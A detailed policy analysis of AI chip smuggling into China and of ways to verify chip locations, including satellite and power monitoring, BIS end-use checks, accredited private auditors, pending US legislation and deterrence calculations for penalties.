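There is no register to test yet, so estimates of smuggling have to start from known cases. The most detailed estimate, from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, is that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. The figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

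Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, and up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000.

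By Epoch's figures, two allegations, the Supermicro case and the Megaspeed gap, make up almost 90 percent of this count, and neither total is proven. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, but Epoch assumed a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

The second estimate starts from the Chinese resale market. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch then averaged random draws from both estimates, with more weight on the first.

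Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, had already made an estimate for 2024 in their work for CNAS. They modeled purchases by shell companies and by cloud fronts, and arrived at a median of about 140,000 chips. In 2023 they had estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch's comparison gives these medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses:

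| Estimate | 2024, in chips | Through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch took its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS result. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, more powerful models.

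#### Why the range is so wide

Most of the uncertainty on the supply side comes from how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of it, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60. If the known cases delivered 130,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch's medians imply, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent and about 160,000 at 80 percent.

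Estimates of how many chips are resold have a similar problem. Reporters found around 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but a typical one might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 70 sellers, the total would be about 14,000 to 840,000 chips a year.

Epoch's combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate it averages, because averaging evens out extreme draws. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates err independently. Both rely partly on the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

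#### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia has disputed much of this. A letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". His claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's list of cases, which includes a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

Nvidia has also made narrower denials. Fortune reports that when the AI company Anthropic described chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales." Nvidia may be right about those stories, but the largest alleged cases involve whole servers sent as freight. According to Gizmodo, Nvidia also said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and then taken apart for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist repeat a similar account from The Information, a technology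 news site, of a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data center to house chips until any Nvidia inspection was over. That account relies on interviews with smugglers, so it is weak evidence for any one shipment. But a lack of tips to a manufacturer doesn't show that its chips are where they should be.

### Looking for data centers from above

Chips in use need electricity and cooling, which a searcher can look for without any record of the chips. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. It confirms the sites with building permits, air-quality permits and company statements. Its catalog, *AI Data Centers*, began with 13 of the largest American sites and covered 75 sites by August 2026.

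Epoch estimates that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. This is a good result for a small group using mostly public sources, but the catalog may miss more than half of the total. Epoch says it misses many data centers under 100 megawatts. A government could find many of these sites by asking their owners, since the sites are not necessarily hidden.

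Smaller sites are also harder to recognize. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without clear outward signs. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how the signs fade as a cluster shrinks. The last column of the table uses the same half-speed assumption as before.

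| H100s in one place | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with heavy cooling equipment | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 63 years |

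A 10,000-chip cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searchers can find most clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. The figure depends largely on one test, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites, the test provides little evidence of where between 1 and 10 megawatts detection fails.

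*How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out that an owner could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though it considers 100,000 difficult to conceal. Some large sites are hard to spot even when nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch notes that a standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

Whether such gaps matter depends on the compute limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s isn't much use for exceeding it in a single run. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10²⁴, and the same cluster could reach that limit in 23 days. According to the draft's supporting analysis, governments could probably bring most AI chips under supervision, but being confident that no party is running a secret project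 on undeclared chips would be a significant challenge.

#### Extra chips at a declared site

An owner can hide unlisted chips without a secret building by putting them beside listed ones. Estimates from satellite images are too imprecise to reveal the extra chips. Epoch finds that its estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site with 50,000 registered chips could therefore hold 20,000 more without clearly contradicting the estimate.

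Site visits are a better check. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden rooms that could house an undeclared cluster. The building's power use could also reveal the extra chips, since 20,000 H100s would add about 20 megawatts. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking suppliers' records, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Orders for far more cooling than the registered chips need would be a reason to visit.

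### Power bills and heat

Electricity records can reveal a data center that can't be recognized from the outside. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load is nearly constant. A utility will certainly notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts, but it can't tell from the load alone that the customer is running AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country. A cluster that draws 0.1 megawatts is harder to find because there are millions of similar commercial customers.

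A verifier also needs the utility's cooperation to get grid data, and a government running a secret project would not allow that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions espionage as another way to get the data. A site with its own generators would not appear in it.

Infrared images show heat without a utility's cooperation. The same paper describes them as particularly promising, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. It also mentions existing methods for detecting underground construction. No published figure appears to exist for how often either approach finds an AI cluster, so both are best used to choose sites to visit.

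### Repairs and software

Broken chips could reveal a hidden cluster. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a cluster of 10,000 will have about 500 failures a year. If the owner sends even one to the manufacturer, its identity number will show that it isn't registered or that it should be in another country. The manufacturer could also check a chip's identity number when the chip requests a software update, but the owner can avoid this by copying updates onto machines that have no internet connection.

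Buyers seem willing to pay for smuggled chips that Nvidia will not service. DigiTimes reports that they paid about 50 percent above the normal price for smuggled B200 chips, and that Chinese vendors offered testing and after-sales support. In Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, Nvidia calls data centers built from smuggled chips a "losing proposition" because it services only authorized products. But if independent repairers can keep the chips running, few will be sent to Nvidia for service.

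A lack of repair requests may be more informative. Grunewald and Fist list it among the signs of a front company, along with low power use and a shortage of customers. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a buyer with 100 chips has less than a 1 percent chance of going a year without a failure. A buyer who claims to run thousands of chips but never asks for a replacement is worth contacting, although the buyer may have spares or use a local repairer.

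### Resale markets

Smuggled chips have been easy to find for sale, partly because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. When sellers stated how many chips they had, the average was about 1,200 per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implies around 100,000 chips in total. They warn that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals don't happen on public websites.

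A verifier would learn more by buying a few chips and reading their identity numbers. The verifier could look up each chip's last recorded owner in the register, and that owner would have to explain the loss. A number missing from the register would be evidence of a gap in coverage. Such purchases would be difficult for BIS. According to Grunewald and Fist, it can do little investigating inside China because of Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

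The method also misses buyers who import chips for themselves. Epoch guesses that these buyers account for about 18 percent of the smuggled total, but it has little direct evidence, since they have no reason to advertise. If China banned the trade, the public listings would probably disappear before the smuggling did.

### Informers

People who work at a hidden site know things that satellites cannot show. Much of the public evidence on smuggling already comes from insiders, such as the eight smugglers The Information interviewed.

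The best evidence that paying for tips works comes from securities enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Each receives 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, so Grunewald and Fist calculate that the tips contributed to penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Bills in Congress would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations. Informants on chip smuggling may face greater danger than those on securities fraud, especially if they live in China, so the SEC's results may not apply to chip smuggling.

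A small site is also less likely to be reported by an informer, because fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does is 87 percent if 200 people know, but 18 percent if 20 do. Small clusters are also the hardest to see by satellite, so a verifier can't treat satellites and informers as independent checks. A cluster of 1,000 chips in an ordinary building with a few trusted technicians could escape both.

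## Who inspects, under what law, at what cost and with what penalties

For chips exported under US rules, the obvious inspector is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already makes end-use checks on foreign buyers. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after. That is a little more than the 1,500 a year that Aarne and Grunewald give. The report has no separate count for AI chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the checks reach less than 1 percent of exported items each year.

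Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks. BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), so each made an average of roughly 135 checks a year. Aarne and Grunewald say one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The annual report doesn't list postings, but the claim is plausible with only 12 officers worldwide. That officer's territory would include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

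BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The increase would pay for nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, or 92 percent of the request, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill is not yet law, but it suggests that Congress is willing to pay for most of the expansion.

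Forty more officers, each making 135 checks a year, could make 5,400 checks a year. Aarne and Grunewald's rate is 840 inspections a year for every million chips, so the new officers could cover more than 6 million chips if they did nothing else. They would have other work, and a thorough chip inspection may take longer than an ordinary end-use check, but the shortage is still only dozens of inspectors.

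BIS keeps incomplete records of its checks, a problem that more officers wouldn't fix. The Inspector General reviewed the files of 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence. For seven, staff could not find any supporting document, not even the report of the visit. A 2020 audit had already found that BIS staff lacked proper procedures, and the guides that BIS wrote in response explained only how to enter data. If BIS kept records of chip inspections in the same way, it could not compare this year's serial numbers with last year's.

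### Permission to inspect abroad

BIS officers have no police powers outside the United States. Under international law, a government needs another country's consent before its officials can search a building there. BIS therefore arranges its checks through US embassies and, in some countries, through the host government. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the company receives an official letter naming the transactions and asking it to schedule a visit as soon as possible. A dishonest owner therefore gets more warning than the one day that a chip inspection needs, and learns which goods to have ready.

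US rules require foreign buyers to produce their records when an authorized BIS official asks. If a company in Johor refuses, BIS can stop it from getting more American goods, but it can't send agents to take the records.

BIS can turn that threat into an agreement by making a license conditional on the buyer's promise to admit inspectors at short notice and show them any chip they choose. The seller can put the same promise in its contract, as Diaz Trade Law recommends, and end deliveries if the buyer breaks it. Chips that BIS allowed into Malaysia without a license before November 2026 carry no such condition, so inspectors' access to them depends on whether the owner hopes to buy more.

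The buyer's promise doesn't bind its government, which can still keep US officials out. The Bureau of Industry and Security has some influence over such governments, because it said in its November rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. A private auditor may get in more easily than an official, because the auditor enters as the company's contractor and exercises no government power. The host government could still forbid the visit under its own security or data laws.

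### Four possible inspectors

BIS, an agency of the Commerce Department, can block a buyer's future purchases and refer a case to prosecutors, which no private inspector can do. But Commerce also decides which chip sales to allow, and companies lobby it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

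The exporter knows its customers and can stop selling to them overnight. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports one such decision, which Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described to the committee on December 3, 2026. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

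Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates that listing to June 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive controlled goods, 17 months later, on November 23, 2026. Nvidia therefore acted far sooner than the government, although Commerce had already asked Nvidia for its sales records by then. But Nvidia had no power to open the boxes, and Megaspeed had most or all of its servers by the time Nvidia stopped selling.

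Exporters also have good reason not to look too hard for missing chips, since each one they find may lose them a customer. Huang, who had earlier denied any diversion, conceded at the hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, though he said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. He also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, then a top Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or to the government. He denied giving her sensitive information.

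It isn't clear who at Nvidia was responsible for such checks. House committees questioned Huang and Teter behind closed doors on the two days before the hearing. Lawmakers said that Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A government that relies on an exporter's inspections should require the exporter to name the person responsible for them.

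Accredited private auditors would have no chip sales to protect and could hire staff faster than a government agency, but they would depend on the companies they inspect for their income.

An international body would get its permission to inspect from states that agree in advance, by treaty, to admit its inspectors, as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do with the IAEA. Of the four inspectors, only an international body might check Chinese-made chips in China and American chips in Virginia under the same rules. Shavit's staffing estimate suggests that it wouldn't have to be large. But it would depend on its members to punish anyone. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it can't fine a company or block a sale. Avellar sees export control as a chance to test inspection methods that such a body could adopt later.

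For export control, it would probably be best for private auditors to make the routine visits and for BIS to repeat some of them and decide on penalties.

### How the private-auditor scheme would work

Aarne and Grunewald's proposal has four steps:

1. BIS accredits audit firms. These could be accounting firms such as the Big Four, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, or new firms that specialize in this work.
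2. Each firm writes an audit plan that explains how it will detect diversion, and BIS approves it.
3. An importer of AI chips hires one of the firms, which makes random visits and any other checks in its plan.
4. The firm reports evidence of a violation to BIS. If it fails to carry out its plan, BIS can penalize it.

BIS could make an audit a condition of a license. It could also create a license exception, so that an importer with an approved auditor wouldn't need a license. Aarne and Grunewald think three employees could start the program in two to five months and six to fourteen could run it, though they call these estimates highly uncertain. BIS has some relevant experience from its Validated End-User program, in which it vets foreign companies in advance, reads their regular reports, arranges site visits and withdraws approval when necessary.

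Audits would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or $2.50 a chip. Aarne and Grunewald put this at 0.005 percent of the purchase price, which implies a price of $50,000 a chip. With 840 visits a year, the budget allows about $3,000 for each. If an auditor costs $150 an hour and the trip costs $1,000, that leaves about 13 hours for travel, preparation, the visit and the report. Switching on and testing 29 boxed servers would by itself take about two days. Aarne and Grunewald call their figure an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, but it is more likely to be too low for visits thorough enough to catch replicas. Even a large error would matter little, because at $10,000 a visit the yearly cost would be $8.40 a chip, less than 0.02 percent of the price.

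The staff estimate leaves less slack. With a million chips, each member of the BIS team would oversee 60 to 140 visits a year. With 10 million chips, each member of the same team would have 600 to 1,400 reports to read, or up to six every working day. The team would then need to grow or use software to pick out the reports that deserve attention.

#### When the importer pays the auditor

A site with 10,000 chips would receive about eight visits a year, for which the auditor would earn roughly $25,000 in total. If the site's owner secretly sold 100 servers at a profit of $120,000 each, he would make $12 million. He could then offer the auditor ten times her annual fee for about 2% of that profit.

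Auditors would face commercial pressure more often than bribes. An importer choosing among several accredited firms has no reason to prefer the strictest. A firm that reports a client loses that client, and others may avoid it. The threat of losing accreditation discourages leniency, but it is much stronger for a firm with an international reputation, like SGS, than for a new company set up to audit chips. Accrediting manufacturers would be riskier still if they could audit their own customers, since the alleged staging in the Supermicro case fooled auditors working for the seller.

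BIS could remove most of the conflict by changing who chooses and pays the auditors. Importers would pay a fixed fee per chip into a common fund, and BIS would assign auditors at random and pay them from it. BIS officers would also repeat a small share of the visits without telling the auditor which ones. Repeating 5 percent would take 42 visits a year per million chips. If an auditor falsified 20 reports, there would be a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that officers would revisit at least one of those sites. Importers could no longer shop for the lowest price, so this is less of a free market than Aarne and Grunewald propose, but auditing firms could still bid for BIS contracts.

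### Bills and license conditions in December 2026

Current US law does not require random inspections of AI chips. The pending bills would not require them either, but they would give inspectors better information.

| Measure | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defense bill, not yet law |
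| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for people who report smuggling | Passed by the Senate, no House vote reported |
| Conditions on H200 sales to China | Testing in a US laboratory and screening of remote users | Issued in January 2026, but Nvidia has halted shipments |
| Draft framework of March 2026 | Site visits for large buyers | Draft |

The Chip Security Act is the furthest along of the bills. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can help prevent diversion, and chip makers would have to report credible signs of diversion. According to Asianet Newsable, the version that a House committee passed in March would also require a study of further safeguards.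 None of the provisions in these accounts would give an inspector the right to enter a foreign data center.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would help with unregistered chips. An informer whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, and employers could not retaliate against the informer. On a fine of $252 million, which the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay in 2026, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention this bill among the measures that lawmakers wanted to add to the defense bill, so its prospects are less certain.

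Sales of H200 chips to China would be the hardest test of inspection by license condition. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. If they had all arrived, Aarne and Grunewald's rate would have required about 740 visits a year inside China. BIS made only 1,840 checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, and the Chinese government, which has little wish to help, would have had to at least tolerate each visit. Laboratory tests before export don't require visits inside China, but they can't show where a chip is a year later.

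The March draft comes closest to an inspection program because it would make site visits a condition of large orders. As a draft, it gives BIS no new powers, but BIS could put the same condition into individual licenses without waiting for Congress.

### What happens when a sampled chip is missing

Most missing chips in an honest company will have an ordinary explanation. A technician may have sent the chip for repair without reporting it, someone may have mistyped the serial number, or the server may have moved to another hall last week. End-use checks fail for similar reasons. Diaz Trade Law mentions a company that moved offices without updating its registration, a receptionist who didn't pass on a letter from the embassy, and a manager who couldn't find a two-year-old invoice.

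The verifier therefore needs a procedure that is fast enough to catch a thief but doesn't ruin a careless owner. One possible sequence is:

1. On the day of the visit, the verifier locks the owner's entries in the register, so that nobody can add a backdated repair or sale.
2. Within three working days, the owner says where the chip is. If it is running, it answers a signed challenge from there.
3. Within two weeks, the owner supplies proof, such as the manufacturer's receipt for a returned chip, and the verifier confirms it with the manufacturer.
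4. Meanwhile, the verifier inspects a larger sample of the same owner's chips.
5. If the explanation is false or too many other chips are missing, the verifier suspends new sales to the owner and its affiliates.
6. Investigators decide whether to seek a fine or a prosecution.

The number of missing chips that should trigger a penalty depends on how often honest owners make record-keeping errors. If an owner has 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, a random sample of 295 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If 0.2 percent of an honest owner's entries are wrong, a sample of that size will contain three or more errors only about 2 percent of the time. Suspending sales at three missing chips would therefore spare nearly all honest owners, but it would catch a theft of 100 chips only about 57 percent of the time. One or two unexplained losses should therefore lead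 to another visit within weeks.

A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a conviction. It has to, because BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Inspector General, and a smuggler who faced only the courts could resell several generations of chips in that time. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the audit period, and only seven had closed. The law gives BIS five years to bring a case, and the official in charge of export enforcement asked Congress in February 2026 to extend this limit.

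Random inspections have little value if nobody acts when a chip is missing, and BIS has often failed to take even the easy steps. Of the 38 checks in the audit that ended with an unfavorable rating, seven had no investigative lead, although BIS's own rules require one.

### Refusing to let the inspector in

Refusing an inspection should itself be a violation, with a penalty at least as large as the one for a missing chip. Otherwise, an owner with missing chips would be better off turning the inspector away.

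The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already put a foreign company on its Unverified List when BIS can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, without showing that the company did anything wrong. Exporters then can't use license exceptions for sales to that company. Before any sale to it that needs no license, they must also get a signed statement in which the company agrees to future checks.

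BIS has used this list sparingly. Inspectors could not complete 94 of the checks in the audit, and eight of those led to a listing. In one case the buyer hadn't responded and had no premises in Hong Kong, its supposed location. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it. BIS is also supposed to add such companies to an internal watch list within days, but one addition took 706 days. It added 19 companies only after the auditors asked, and never added another 15.

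Sometimes the host government blocks the visit, and the owner can do nothing about it. Since October 2022, if a government is still preventing a check 60 days after the company was added to the Unverified List, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List. This may punish an innocent company, but the alternative is worse, because a government that wanted to hide diverted chips could protect every owner by refusing visas. The verifier can stop new sales whether the government or the owner blocks the check, and fine only owners who refuse on their own.

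### When cheating doesn't pay

Whether inspections deter smuggling depends on the chance of being caught and what happens afterward. Let *p* be the chance that a cheat is caught and punished, *L* the loss he then suffers, and *G* the gain if he gets away with it. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

pL > (1 − p)G

Suppose G is $120,000 for an eight-chip server. This is plausible because the server costs $320,000 at $40,000 a chip, and the 50 percent markup that buyers reportedly paid for smuggled B200s would bring in $160,000 before expenses.

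The condition assumes that a cheat who is caught doesn't keep the gain. Random audits usually discover a loss after the buyer in China has paid, so the smuggler may well keep his profit. The penalty then has to satisfy pL > G, which makes a large difference when detection is likely:

| Chance of punishment | Smallest L if he forfeits the gain | Smallest L if he keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,280,000 | $2,400,000 |
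| 20% | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 95% | $6,300 | $126,000 |

With a 95 percent chance of punishment, a fine of $6,300 is enough to deter a violation only if the authorities also recover the profit. Otherwise the fine has to be 20 times as high.

US law allows fines large enough to deter smuggling, but actual fines can be much lower. The maximum civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction, as it was for Applied Materials, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). For a $320,000 server that is $640,000. If a smuggler who is caught also forfeits his gain, that fine would deter him when p, the chance of being caught, is above 16 percent. The engineering company Exyte paid only $1.5 million over goods worth about $2.85 million, partly because it had reported itself. At that ratio the fine for a server would be about $168,000,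 and p would have to exceed 42 percent.

BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further. People also risk prison, and the defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years if convicted.

The weak term is p, the probability that a smuggler is caught and punished. It is lower than the detection probability from the sampling formulas because the authorities must also identify whoever is responsible and punish him. If inspections detect 95 percent of diversions but only one detected smuggler in ten pays a penalty, p is 9.5 percent, and the penalty L must exceed $1.1 million a server to deter him, even if he also loses his gain. Raising the share who pay to one in two would lower the required penalty to about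 $133,000. With detection already at 95 percent, spending on investigators does more for deterrence than spending on a larger sample.

#### Shell companies

For a large cloud provider, L includes all the chips it hopes to buy in the future, so even a moderate risk of losing access should deter its management from cheating. Losing access would matter little to a shell company that exists to place one or two orders, because it has no later purchases planned.

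Suppose a shell company has $50,000 in the bank and diverts 100 servers, for a gain of $12 million. A court can fine the company any amount, but the government can collect only $50,000. Even if the owners lost their profit whenever they were caught, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 99.6 percent to deter them. Rewards for informers would also be less effective, since the Senate bill pays them from the fines the government collects.

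The remedy is to put the loss on someone who can't disappear. BIS could hold the seller responsible, much as in Shavit's chain of custody, which would make the seller check new customers more carefully. It could also require a deposit from buyers without a track record. Based on the table, the deposit would be $240,000 a server if the chance of detection is 50 percent and a smuggler keeps his gain. That is three-quarters of the server's price, and at 5 percent interest it would cost an honest buyer $12,000 a year. This is too much to ask of every buyer, but it may be reasonable for a new company if the deposit is returned after a year or two of clean inspections.

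### Objections from the chip industry

Eastland recalls the industry's complaint that tracking is untested, but that complaint has been much weaker since Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers. Even so, software that works for customers who want to please their supplier may not work against owners who try to feed it false information.

Even a generous estimate puts the direct cost of inspections at a few dollars a chip, which makes it harder to oppose them on that ground. Waiting for a license could cost far more. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and a $50,000 chip that loses its value evenly over five years would lose about $1,700 in those 62 days. Under the license exception that Aarne and Grunewald propose, importers would accept audits in exchange for skipping this wait, and many companies might find that worthwhile.

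Small buyers have a better case against the cost of inspections. A $3,000 visit to the owner of a single eight-chip server, worth $400,000 at the same price, costs 0.75 percent of the server's value, or 150 times the average in the proposal. Letting these owners send in a chip or take part in a video inspection would cost less, but it would provide weaker evidence from the group in which shell companies are easiest to hide.

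As with location checks, the largest worry is lost sales. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026. It has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, but that results from decisions about which chips may go there, not from inspections. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need a license in most cases, and agreeing to inspections may be their quickest way to get American chips.

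Exporters also object to being penalized for other people's mistakes. If a customer's receptionist loses a letter from the embassy, for example, the exporter can lose its license exceptions for that customer. Diaz Trade Law thinks most failed checks come from poor communication and advises exporters to brief customers in writing before the first visit. A verifier could help by offering a second appointment within days, as long as the verifier chooses the date and seals the building's servers in the meantime.
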